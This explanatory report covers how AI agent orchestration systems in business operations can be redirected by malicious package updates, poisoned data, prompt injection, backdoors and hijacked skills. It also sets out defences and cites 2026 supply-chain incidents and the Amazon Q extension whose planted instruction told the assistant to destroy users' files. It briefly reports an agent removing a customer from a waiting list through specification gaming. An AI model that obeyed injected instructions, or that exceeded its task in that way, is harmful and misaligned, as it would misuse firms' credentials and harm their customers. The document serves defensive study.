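# Bad updates, data poisoning and hostile control of AI orchestration software in automated business operations

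## How AI orchestration software runs business operations, and what can redirect it

AI orchestration software, or an orchestrator, coordinates artificial-intelligence models in a business process. It controls which model handles each step, what that model reads, and which other systems it can act in. Firms use it to pay invoices, answer customers and change records. The orchestrator works through agents, which are AI models set up to carry out a task by choosing and taking actions, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. A bad update to the software can redirect those actions, as can false or manipulative material in the data the system learns from or consults, or an intruder who gains control of the orchestrator.

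AI orchestration software has no settled name. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Larger systems add software to orchestrate several sub-agents, and some run with little or no human oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, calls the same layer a "harness" because the engineered system, not the model alone, delivers the capability. This implies that someone who alters the orchestrator can change what the whole system does without touching the model.

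By the end of 2025 these systems were moving into real use, though people in the industry disagreed about how far. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open-source security community, released its list of agent risks, its co-chair Steve Wilson described a move that year from experiments to real deployments. Tal Skverer of the security firm Astrix, commenting on the same release, thought production systems were still in their early stages. Keren Katz, who co-led the list, added that companies often do not realise agents are running in their environments.

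### One invoice, step by step

A hypothetical firm receives 400 invoices a day, averaging €2,500 each, so its system pays out €1 million a day. A supplier emails an invoice to the firm's accounts address.

1. The email's arrival starts the process. The orchestrator opens the workflow definition, the stored description of the steps, prompts and rules for handling invoices.
2. The orchestrator assembles a text for the model. The text contains the firm's standing instructions, the email and its attachment, and any relevant notes from the agent's memory, which holds what the agent saved from earlier tasks (that this supplier bills in two parts, say).
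3. The model answers with a request to use a tool, meaning a function it can call, in this case "look up supplier". The orchestrator runs the function, using a stored credential (a password, key or token that lets software act in another system), and gives the model the supplier's record, including a bank account number.
4. The model asks for the purchase order in the same way and compares quantities and prices with the invoice.
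5. If they match, the model requests the payment tool and supplies a payee, an account and an amount. The orchestrator sends the instruction to the bank.

The model produces text and has no direct connection to the bank. The orchestrator turns some of that text into actions, using the firm's own credentials. The bank therefore receives an ordinary, properly authenticated payment order even if someone has tampered with an earlier step.

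### What steers the payment, and who can change it

Seven things in this process affect where the €2,500 goes. Different people can change each one, including some who do not work for the firm.

- Program code: the orchestrator itself and the packages it depends on, which are units of reusable software that developers download from public registries. The firm's engineers choose when to install a version. Outside developers decide what is in it.
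- The model. If the firm rents a model over the internet, the vendor can change it. If the firm runs its own copy, its engineers can.
- Prompts and settings, including the workflow definition and the choice of model for each step. System administrators can edit these, and so, in many firms, can the finance staff who own the process.
- Add-ons: tools, connectors or written "skills" from outside authors. An employee plugs one in, and its author may go on publishing new versions for years.
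- Operational data: the emails, invoices, supplier records and orders that the system reads while it works. Clerks and suppliers change these daily. Anyone who knows the accounts address can add to the inbox.
- Memory. The agent writes its own notes, drawing on what it has read, so a person who influences its reading can influence its notes.
- Credentials. Administrators issue and revoke them, but anyone who obtains a copy can use one.

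Firms with serious change control have usually applied it to program code, reviewing and approving changes and recording who made them. Very few have similar controls for incoming email, because until recently an email could do little until a person read it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partners in allied countries, treats every component of an agent system as adding to its attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. On that view, a firm's security plan should cover the accounts inbox as well as the server.

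### Three routes

The table sorts the ways of redirecting payments by where the trouble enters.

| Route | What it changes | How long it lasts | Defensive task that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update | Program code, add-ons, the model, prompts or settings | Until the firm removes the faulty version and repairs what it did | Vetting new versions; testing changes and releasing them in stages |
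| Poisoned data | The model's weights, through training data; or what the agent reads, through documents, records and memory | One task for a single email; until someone corrects it for a record or memory note; until the firm replaces or retrains the model for weights | Checking the model and its training data; protecting what the system reads |
| Hostile control | Anything the orchestrator can edit or reach | Until the firm shuts the intruder out, replaces exposed credentials and reverses the changes | Securing the orchestration server and its credentials |

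Payment limits, monitoring and recovery plans apply whichever way the trouble came in.

A bad update does harm through the number of transactions it affects. Suppose a new version of the order-matching connector reports a match when there is none. Every invoice after installation goes through unchecked, and if nobody notices for three days, the invented firm will have paid 1,200 invoices worth €3 million without real verification. Most of them would probably be genuine, which is one reason such a fault can go unnoticed.

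Data poisoning, which means planting false or manipulative material in data that a system learns from or consults, can be much narrower. Where the material is planted matters more than how much of it there is. A forged invoice that the agent accepts costs the invented firm about €2,500 once. A false account number in a supplier's record diverts every later payment meant for that supplier, which at two average invoices a week comes to about €5,000 a week until the supplier complains. Poisoning can also happen earlier, in the training data used to set a model's internal weights, and can leave a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears.

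Hostile control has the widest reach. An intruder with administrative access to the orchestrator can rewrite the workflow definition or use the stored credentials directly, with no agent involved. The ceiling of €1 million a day then no longer holds, because the payment credential may permit transfers that don't correspond to any invoice. Security writers sometimes call this a takeover, meaning seizure of the software, not purchase of the company.

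One kind of tampering can lead to another. A malicious update may copy credentials that let an attacker take control of the software, and an intruder may plant false records that remain after the intrusion ends. A firm that finds one kind of tampering therefore has reason to look for the others.

### Accidents and attacks

A payment can be redirected without anyone trying to steal it. NIST distinguishes between attacks that work through data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still endangers the system. An agent of the third kind may meet the literal terms of its goal in a way its owner did not want, which researchers call specification gaming. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) relays one small case, in which an assistant asked to book gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list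 and could not undo it.

A bad update can be accidental or deliberate. Accidental ones tend to be noticed because they cause duplicate payments, misplace a decimal point or stop the queue, and people complain. An attacker chooses the destination account and has good reason to keep the amounts ordinary. At first, however, the firm may see only that money has gone to the wrong place.

Some defences work whether the cause is an accident or an attack. A cap on daily payments to a new account, for example, limits the loss from both a software fault and fraud. The right response, however, depends on the cause. Restoring the previous version may be enough to fix a fault, but it does not invalidate credentials that an intruder has stolen. Until the firm has evidence of an accident, it is safer to treat the incident as an attack.

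### How this differs from older automation

Firms automated invoice processing long before language models existed. A conventional program compares the number in an invoice's amount field with a number in the order. It does not treat anything a supplier types in the remarks field as instructions.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older flaw. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers could type SQL commands into a web form and have the database run them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. The fix works because the engine handles commands and data differently.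 A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and it receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one sequence.

Text in the material a model reads can therefore pass for an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. Developers can make this less likely by training models to prioritize genuine instructions or by marking off outside material. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that does not make one, and that a complete fix may never come. Although this argument is about how current models work, a firm choosing controls today cannot count on a complete fix. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, calls the failure "instruction boundary collapse" and puts it first among six structural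 weaknesses of agents.

An orchestrator also concentrates access. In an office without agents, the mailbox, supplier database, order system and bank connection may each have separate logins and be handled by different people. The orchestrator holds credentials for all four. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. Its owner gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action. The attack requires only excessive permissions and one weak component.

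Agents are also harder to test than conventional code. The same agencies warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, so a hundred correct payments in a trial are weaker evidence that the next one will be correct. They add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A clerk who spent one minute on each of 400 invoices a day would need more than six and a half hours to check them.

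Malicious updates and stolen passwords are old problems, and the agencies want firms to manage agents within their existing security programmes because, they argue, AI systems are still IT systems. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view among those who answered NIST's consultation. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring novel threats and that these worries hold back adoption, but also that established security principles remain relevant and need adapting. That seems right for the three routes. Ordinary security practice does much to counter bad updates and hostile control, even if an orchestrator makes their consequences more serious, but it helps least against a poisoned document that the system must read to do its job.

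### The official guidance

Most of the public advice is recent, and some of the most relevant parts do not exist yet. NIST plans versions of SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls that many organisations use as a checklist, for single-agent and multi-agent systems. On 20 October 2026 NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases. The available drafts were a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system. The project's title is new because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so a search for NIST's AI guidance can now miss some of it. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, covers voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research into how agents prove their identity.

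Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST and two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, have listed ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents, from preparation to reporting. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), which draws on more than 100 contributors, lists risks including the hijacking of an agent's behaviour, the misuse of its tools and the abuse of its identity and privileges. It is a practical starting point for a threat list, though a firm would still need to work out which of the ten risks matters most in its own accounts department.

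The broadest document is the guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, written by six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to start small, to widen an agent's access only as evidence accumulates, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

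Paying out €1 million a day is hard to call low-risk, so on a plain reading the invented firm already departs from the advice. The agencies evidently expect some firms to do the same, since their own scenarios include agents that approve payments and handle refunds. Such a firm can come closer to the advice by having the agent read invoices and propose payments, while conventional software, with rules that no prompt can alter, decides which proposals go through and which wait for a person.

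## Vetting new versions of the software and its add-ons

Fixed payment rules protect a firm only while the program that applies them is sound, and that program changes often. An orchestrator can depend on hundreds of packages. Strangers maintain most of them, and a new version of any package may come out on any day. Vetting means deciding which versions to install, how soon, and on what evidence.

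### How an update reaches a running orchestrator

Suppose the engineers at the invoice firm wrote their orchestrator in Python and keep a file listing the packages it needs. For each package, the file either specifies one exact version or allows a range, such as anything newer than the version they first used.

1. An engineer changes something in the firm's own code, perhaps the wording of a reminder email.
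2. A build server, which is a machine that assembles and tests software automatically, reads the list and fetches the packages from PyPI, the public registry for Python. Where the file leaves the version open, the server normally takes the newest one that fits.
3. Those packages have lists of their own, so the server also fetches packages that the firm's engineers may never have heard of.
4. The server bundles everything together and sends it to the machines that handle invoices.

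The engineer meant only to change an email but may have left the payment system running code that a stranger published ten minutes earlier. That code has the permissions of whatever program loads it. On the build server it can often read the credentials for releasing the firm's software, and on the invoice machines it can read the orchestrator's credentials.

A registry accepts a new version from anyone who presents a valid publishing credential for the package. An attacker who steals one can publish malware under the package's real name, and users' build servers will install it automatically. Most malware on PyPI instead arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, and someone has to install it by mistake. PyPI's *Incident Report*, which covers two attacks on established packages in March 2026, explains that the newer method, using stolen credentials, spreads because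 the malware collects more credentials from developers' machines, which the attackers use to compromise more packages.

### Four attacks on agent software in 2026

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many vendors' models through one interface, which puts it near the centre of any orchestrator that uses it. In March 2026, a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, exposed a publishing credential. Attackers then released versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials and files when installed. They did the same with telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

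The next target was durabletask, a Microsoft package that Snyk's *The AntV Supply Chain Campaign Expands* (2026) describes as a tool for orchestrating workflows that can carry on after a crash. On 19 May attackers uploaded three malicious versions within 35 minutes. *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026) links the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group it also connects to LiteLLM. The malicious code ran only on Linux, so it mostly affected servers and missed many developers' laptops. It collected credentials for the large cloud services and for password managers, and tried to spread to neighbouring machines. On some machines with Israeli or Iranian settings, it could also erase every file.

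Microsoft withdrew the three versions the same day, but on 5 June someone used the same contributor's account to plant malicious files in the project's source code. Kurmi infers that either nobody had fully replaced the stolen credentials or the contributor had lost control of them again. The June incident compromised 73 of Microsoft's open-source projects, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Microsoft said it had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the affected material.

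Later in June, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer who could publish every package in Mastra, a family of JavaScript packages for building agents. On 17 June the attacker released new versions of more than 140 of them. Microsoft (2026) found that the only change to the main package was that it now required an extra package, which imitated a popular date library. The code that came with the imitation checked browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and copied browsing history. The attackers then installed software for lasting remote control on machines of particular interest. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly targets the financial sector and primarily seeks cryptocurrency.

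The most recent of the four involved Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents and multi-agent workflows. On 17 November an attacker published two bad versions, 33 minutes apart, with code that looked for credentials to Azure (Microsoft's cloud service) and to build systems. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free web service that stores only a limited number of messages. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, puts the number captured at 50 or fewer. *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (KBY Technologies, 2026) points out that applications kept working normally because the bad versions still loaded the genuine core of the framework. The second version appeared after the first clean-up had begun, so removing the first version had not stopped the attacker from publishing. As of 22 November Microsoft had not explained how the attacker got in.

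| Package | Date in 2026 | Time available | Downloads | What the code sought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | March | 2 h 32 min | 119,000 of the bad versions | Credentials and files | PyPI |
| durabletask | 19 May | 1 h 45 min | 400,000 in an ordinary month | Cloud, server and password-manager credentials | Kurmi |
| Mastra | 17 June | No figure given | No figure given | Cryptocurrency wallets, browsing history, details of the machine | Microsoft |
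| Agent Framework | 17 November | 45 to 55 min | 41,000 in an ordinary week | Azure and build-system credentials | Read; KBY Technologies |

These attacks were mainly used to steal credentials or search for cryptocurrency. Accounts of them don't mention rewritten workflow definitions or redirected supplier payments. But for a firm whose orchestrator can pay bills, credential theft may be only the first stage.

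A poisoned extension can do great damage even if it is available only briefly. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes one for a code editor that was available for roughly 18 minutes in May. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, identified the extension as the origin of an intrusion in which attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's own internal repositories.

### Updates that carry instructions for the AI

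In July 2025, an attacker got a change into the code-editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it to users. The payload was an instruction to the assistant itself to destroy users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said afterwards that a mistake in the added code had kept the instruction from running.

The June 2026 attack on the durabletask source code combined the two approaches. Kurmi found planted files that would start a credential stealer when a developer opened the project in any of four coding tools. One of the files was a rule written for the tool's AI model.

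Most tools that inspect packages look for suspicious program behaviour, such as code that reads password files. They may miss an instruction to a model, which is ordinary prose and may sit in a file that looks like documentation. Many agent packages include prompts, so an added sentence could change how an invoice agent treats a mismatched order without altering any executable code. Reviewers therefore need to check changes to text files as carefully as changes to program code.

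### How far a bad version gets in two and a half hours

PyPI published enough detail about LiteLLM to work out how firms were installing it. Someone reported the bad versions 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked them about 1 hour 12 minutes later. They were available for 2 hours 32 minutes in total.

Users normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute by PyPI's average. At that rate, they would install it about 258,400 times in 152 minutes. Users installed the bad versions 119,000 times, or 46% of that total. PyPI puts the share at 40 to 50% and concludes that these installs were unpinned, meaning that nobody had fixed the version and the installer took the latest.

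The percentage is rough because it assumes that those two and a half hours were typical of the week. Downloads are also not a count of victims, since one build server may fetch the same package dozens of times a day. Still, close to half of all installs of a package central to many AI systems took the newest version. Most of the others avoided the bad release without anyone having to detect it, because they requested an older version by number.

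For firms that didn't fix versions, the chance of installing packages during the LiteLLM window also depended on how often they reinstalled them. A firm that reinstalled once a day at a random time had about a one in ten chance, since the window lasted 152 of the day's 1,440 minutes. A firm that reinstalled every hour was certain to do so at least once during the window.

### Waiting three days

A cooldown is a rule that makes the installer ignore any package version until it has been public for a set time, which gives researchers and registry staff time to find malware first. PyPI uses three days as its example, and the common Python installers, pip and uv, have settings for it. PyPI advises setting the rule once for the whole machine, so that it applies even when an engineer in a hurry forgets about it.

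A three-day wait before installing new versions would have been long enough in the 2026 cases. The bad versions of LiteLLM, durabletask and Agent Framework were removed within three hours, and those of telnyx within four. Microsoft doesn't say when the Mastra packages were removed, but its account, updated on 19 June, describes them as already gone, and a 72-hour wait from their release would have lasted into 20 June. A one-day wait would have kept out the bad versions of the four Python packages, but three days allows for slower detection, for instance over a weekend.

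Malware can still be discovered if every firm waits before installing new releases, because security firms scan them without waiting for customers to install them. Discovery does depend partly on victims, and 13 reports from worried users helped PyPI to act on LiteLLM. But Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected each bad version of Agent Framework within three minutes of publication. Amazon's scanning service published a warning about durabletask 28 minutes after the first upload, before the attackers had released the second and third versions. Removal was slower, taking another 77 minutes. A firm whose installer checks for published warnings can benefit from this early detection even without a cooldown.

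A 72-hour wait before installing a new version doesn't protect against malware that nobody finds in that time. The wait works well against current attacks that steal quickly, but it may work less well once it is common, because attackers will then have a reason to keep their code inactive for longer.

### When waiting is the greater danger

Many new versions fix security flaws, and attackers learn where a flaw is when its fix is published. Suppose a developer announces a flaw and releases the fix at the same moment, and attackers begin using the flaw 20 hours later, as they did in 2026 with Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows. A firm that holds every release for 72 hours would run the vulnerable version for 72 − 20 = 52 hours during the attacks. In that time the invoice firm, at €1 million a day, would send about €2.2 million of payments through a server that attackers already know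 how to break into.

The cooldown therefore needs an exemption for security fixes. PyPI recommends pairing the wait with a scanner that checks installed packages against lists of known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools that propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

The firm can hold routine releases for 72 hours but send a release to a named engineer at once if it repairs a published vulnerability in a version the firm is running. The engineer checks that an official advisory or vulnerability database names that exact release as the fix. The release notes are not enough, because whoever controls the publishing account writes them and could call a malicious version an urgent repair. The engineer then lifts the wait for that version of that package only, but still checks where the release came from and tests it briefly.

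A fix is also more urgent if outsiders can reach the vulnerable part over the internet. The firm should then install it within hours, and can cut off outside access or stop the service until it does. If the flaw is in a feature the firm has switched off, a three-day delay adds little risk.

### Fixing exactly what the installer may fetch

While the firm waits out the cooldown on a new version, a lock file keeps it on the old one. The lock file lists every package the orchestrator needs, including those that other packages depend on, with the exact version and a checksum for each. The checksum is a long number calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different number. Before installing a package, the installer recalculates the checksum and stops if it does not match. PyPI warns that a plain list of version numbers, such as the output of the popular command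 "pip freeze", does not count as a lock file because it has no checksums.

The Mastra attack shows why the list has to cover dependencies at every level. The new versions of Mastra required the imitation date library but allowed newer releases of it. The attackers first published a harmless copy of the library and then, about 18 hours later, a malicious one. An engineer who looked up the version that Mastra named would have found clean code, while the installer fetched the malicious release. A lock file made before the attack would not have included the imitation library.

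But a lock file can also lock in a malicious version. An engineer who refreshed it while the malicious LiteLLM release was available would have recorded that release with a correct checksum, and every later build would have installed it from any store that still held a copy. So the firm has to apply the cooldown when it refreshes the lock file. The tools on the build server need the same treatment. The LiteLLM compromise began with a security scanner, and PyPI advises developers to pin the versions of everything their build systems run, using identifiers that nobody can later reassign to different code.

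Larger firms often add a private mirror, their own store of approved packages. Build servers fetch packages from the mirror and have no access to the public registry. This gives the firm one place to enforce the cooldown, block a bad version and look up which machines installed it. A mirror that automatically copies every new release adds little protection, and it may keep supplying a malicious version after the public registry has removed it.

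Some installers, including npm, the main registry and installer for JavaScript, run a script from the package during installation. The Mastra attack relied on npm doing this. Microsoft recommends switching such scripts off. Engineers then have to individually allow the few legitimate packages that need their scripts, which is tedious but takes only a few minutes for each.

Switching off scripts would not have stopped every attack. Read explains that the stealer in Agent Framework ran each time Python started on the machine, even if no program used the framework. According to KBY Technologies, the security firm JFrog warns that the ordinary uninstall command also starts Python and so runs the stealer again. The malicious code in durabletask ran when a program loaded the package. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, tested the package on a monitored machine. It made only ordinary connections to PyPI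 during installation, so a trial that checked only whether it installed without errors would have passed it. Once a program loaded the package, it stole credentials in less than four seconds.

In a useful trial, the firm runs the new version on an isolated machine with fake credentials and records what it reads and which outside addresses it contacts. If a version that should only match orders opens password files, the firm finds out without exposing real credentials. Any real machine that ran a bad version needs its credentials replaced.

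### Checking where a version came from

Well-run projects publish new versions through a build pipeline rather than from a developer's laptop. The pipeline automatically takes the public source code, tests it, packages it and sends it to the registry. A version published any other way deserves suspicion, and outsiders can often tell that it bypassed the pipeline.

Mastra is the clearest example. The project's pipeline had published every version of its main package up to 1.13.0, but someone published version 1.13.1 by hand, from an account with an address at an anonymous email service. The public source code contained no matching change, and the new version required an additional package that was less than a day old. Microsoft says its analysts discovered the attack through this unusual publishing pattern, without first having to decipher the disguised code.

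Two of the other cases showed similar signs. Kurmi found no matching release in Microsoft's public source code for any of the three bad durabletask versions, and no sign that the pipeline had run. Read found no matching release for Agent Framework 1.26.1 either. That version also came as one file instead of the project's usual two, and without its usual companion package.

A firm can set its mirror to check, before admitting a new version, whether the version came from the same publishing pipeline as the last one, whether the public source code contains a matching release, and whether the version requires any package that the last one did not. If a result is unexpected, the firm has reason to hold the version and ask the project about it. An unexpected result does not prove an attack, since a maintainer may publish by hand when the pipeline breaks.

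Registries are making the comparison easier. PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme verifies the identity of a pipeline on a supported service and gives it a short-lived credential, so developers no longer need to store one that works for months. The scheme also supports attestations, which are signed records of which pipeline published a file. The durabletask project did not use Trusted Publishers, and Kurmi argues that the scheme would have prevented the direct upload. LiteLLM and telnyx adopted it after their attacks.

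Provenance of this kind shows how a package was published but not whether its code is safe, because an attacker can run a pipeline too. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* uncovered a campaign whose operator set up a new project with harmless public source code in July 2026. The project's pipeline then published a different, malicious file to PyPI using the same kind of short-lived credential. Anyone who checked only whether a pipeline had published the package would have accepted it. The check works best on established packages, where the firm can compare a new release with many earlier ones.

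### Add-ons that change after approval

A new version of a package has a new number, which at least tells a firm that it exists, but an add-on can change without one. This is a particular problem with skills, which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with program code, that an agent loads and follows. A skill might tell an invoice agent how to handle a certain supplier's credit notes. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can act through the agent's own logged-in sessions. An attacker who can get the agent to use the bank credential this way doesn't have to steal it.

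In June 2026 the security firm AIR reported an experiment with a fake skill. AIR got the skill accepted into a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, the site's equivalent of likes, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill contained nothing harmful, and every scanner AIR tried marked it safe. It directed the agent to follow setup instructions on an outside web page, which at first led to genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page. Agents that followed the new instructions ran a script, which in this demonstration only sent the user's email address to AIR.

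AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR is the only source for this number, and it was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the figure from AIR's report, *Story of Skills*, but Sequoia is an investor in AIR, so this is not independent confirmation. Whatever the true number, the scanners can be evaded. Three weeks earlier, another security firm, Trail of Bits, had slipped skills past several of the same scanners. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings. Because scanners agree so rarely, a clean result from one of them is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

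Criminals were using a similar delay that summer. In a report of August 2026, Zenity Labs traced a family of skills copied from Paperclip, a popular AI tool. By 5 July the copies were on skills.sh, a public registry for skills, and were still harmless. On 11 July the operator added instructions that led agents to download and run a credential stealer. The skills trended on the registry for much of July. The companies hosting them removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

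The registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. Zenity stresses that the installs do not each represent a separate user, partly because many of the skills refer to one another, and says it does not know how many victims there were.

A three-day cooldown would have failed here. If counted from the skills' first appearance on 5 July, it would have expired on 8 July, three days before they became malicious. If counted from the malicious change on 11 July, it would have expired on 14 July, 19 days before the skills were removed. The same operator also put two malicious packages on PyPI that month, and researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI has an established group of people who scan new releases and report malware. Until skill registries have something comparable, a firm cannot assume that a skill that has been public for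 some time has had much scrutiny.

The malicious instruction was also easy to miss. A reviewer who read only a skill's main file would see a description of a legitimate task and approve the skill. The harmful command was in a separate setup document that the agent would open only when it needed to install something. Skill authors commonly divide instructions this way to limit how much text a model has to read at once.

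Counts of malicious skills vary widely. ESET (2026), a security company, analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026 and found about 25,000 suspicious (roughly one in 36) and over 3,000 malicious (roughly one in 300). Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the suspicious group grew from around 10,000 and the malicious group from about 600 during the reporting period. But the total number of skills was also growing rapidly (ESET's announcement on WeLiveSecurity, 2026), so the rise does not establish that the average skill became more dangerous.

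According to Unit 42, Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed for the agent platform OpenClaw in the weeks after the platform's release. That is about fifty times ESET's rate. The two companies examined different collections at different times, and may have defined "malicious" differently. The invoice firm's own risk depends on where its staff look for skills and who checks them, so neither figure measures it.

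### Approving an add-on, and approving it again

The standard advice, which The Hacker News summarises, is to treat skills as software by taking them from a single source the firm controls, fixing their versions, and checking them again when anything changes. The invoice firm could do this as follows.

1. The firm finds out which add-ons its agents already use. Employees install many of them without any review, so the first list is likely to contain surprises.
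2. It removes the ones nobody needs and copies the rest into its own store. Agents may load add-ons only from there.
3. A reviewer reads every file in the add-on, including setup guides and examples, and follows every link. If the agent needs instructions from an outside page, the reviewer copies the text into the approved version and deletes the link.
4. The firm records a checksum for the complete folder. The orchestrator recalculates it each time an agent loads the add-on, and refuses to load a folder that has changed.
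5. When the author releases a new version, the agents stay on the approved one until a reviewer has read the differences and approved them.

Deleting outside links protects against the method used in AIR's experiment. A checksum alone would not have helped, because nothing inside the skill changed. Step 4 would have protected a firm that approved the Paperclip copies between 5 and 10 July. A firm that came across them later would have depended on the reviewer opening the setup document.

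A firm has less control over add-ons that run on their author's servers, such as a connector to an outside tax-checking service. The firm can record the descriptions of the tools the service offers and suspend the connector if those descriptions change. But it cannot take a checksum of code on someone else's machine, and the author can change that code between one invoice and the next. Approval should therefore depend mostly on how little the connector can do. A tax checker needs an amount and a tax number, but not bank details or access to the payment tool.

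Vetting takes staff time, and a reviewer who faces forty changed add-ons at once will start approving them unread. The practical remedy is to use fewer add-ons. An accounts department may need five, and it can ask for a reason before adding a sixth.

The list of installed add-ons also helps when one of them turns out to be malicious, because taking a skill off a public registry does not remove the copies people have already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that users of the Paperclip copies remain at risk until they delete them by hand. A firm can do that quickly only if it knows which agents have them.

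## Testing and staging changes to models, prompts and settings

A firm that vets every package and add-on can still have its payments redirected when an administrator rewords a prompt, a finance manager relaxes the rule for matching invoices to orders, or the vendor replaces the model. These changes come through approved channels, usually from well-meaning people, and contain no malware for a scanner to find.

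Even one wrong setting can disrupt service across a region. In March 2026 an AI agent on Zendesk, a customer-service platform, had a default reply that pointed to an inactive dialog. Zendesk's *Post mortem March 12 2026* (2026) explains that the error made conversations loop between internal services until those services became overloaded. Chats and emails slowed or failed for some customers across the European region for nearly three and a half hours.

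The usual protection is a staged release, which applies a change to a small share of the work first and extends it only if results remain acceptable. The best-documented failure of a staged deployment happened in 2012 and involved neither AI nor an attacker.

### One missed server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

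Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and stopped the function at the right point, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

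Orders carrying the flag began to arrive on 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customer's request. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight installed the new code in stages but did not stage its use. The trading programme that used the flag opened on 1 August, so the earlier days of the rollout could not show how the servers would treat flagged orders. A stage can test a change only if it handles real work of the kind the change affects.

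The invoice firm can avoid the main mistakes by handling every change to a model, prompt, workflow rule or setting in the same order:

1. Record the change as a new version.
2. Have a second person approve it.
3. Fix the version of the model it will run with.
4. Replay past invoices through it.
5. Release it to a small share of live invoices.
6. Widen the release or go back, according to conditions written down before the release began.

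### Recording and approving a change

The version record should cover the prompts, workflow definition, model, settings and add-ons together. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so the firm needs to know which versions ran together on a given day. The record also lets the firm restore that combination.

Requiring a second person to approve changes protects against both mistakes and deliberate edits, but only if software enforces the requirement. On 14 May 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service. xAI had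 a review process for prompt changes, but the company admitted in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced that this process "was circumvented".

The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, though xAI took more than a day to explain it. The company had a warning three months earlier, in February, when its co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's unapproved prompt edit for Grok's brief refusal to use sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

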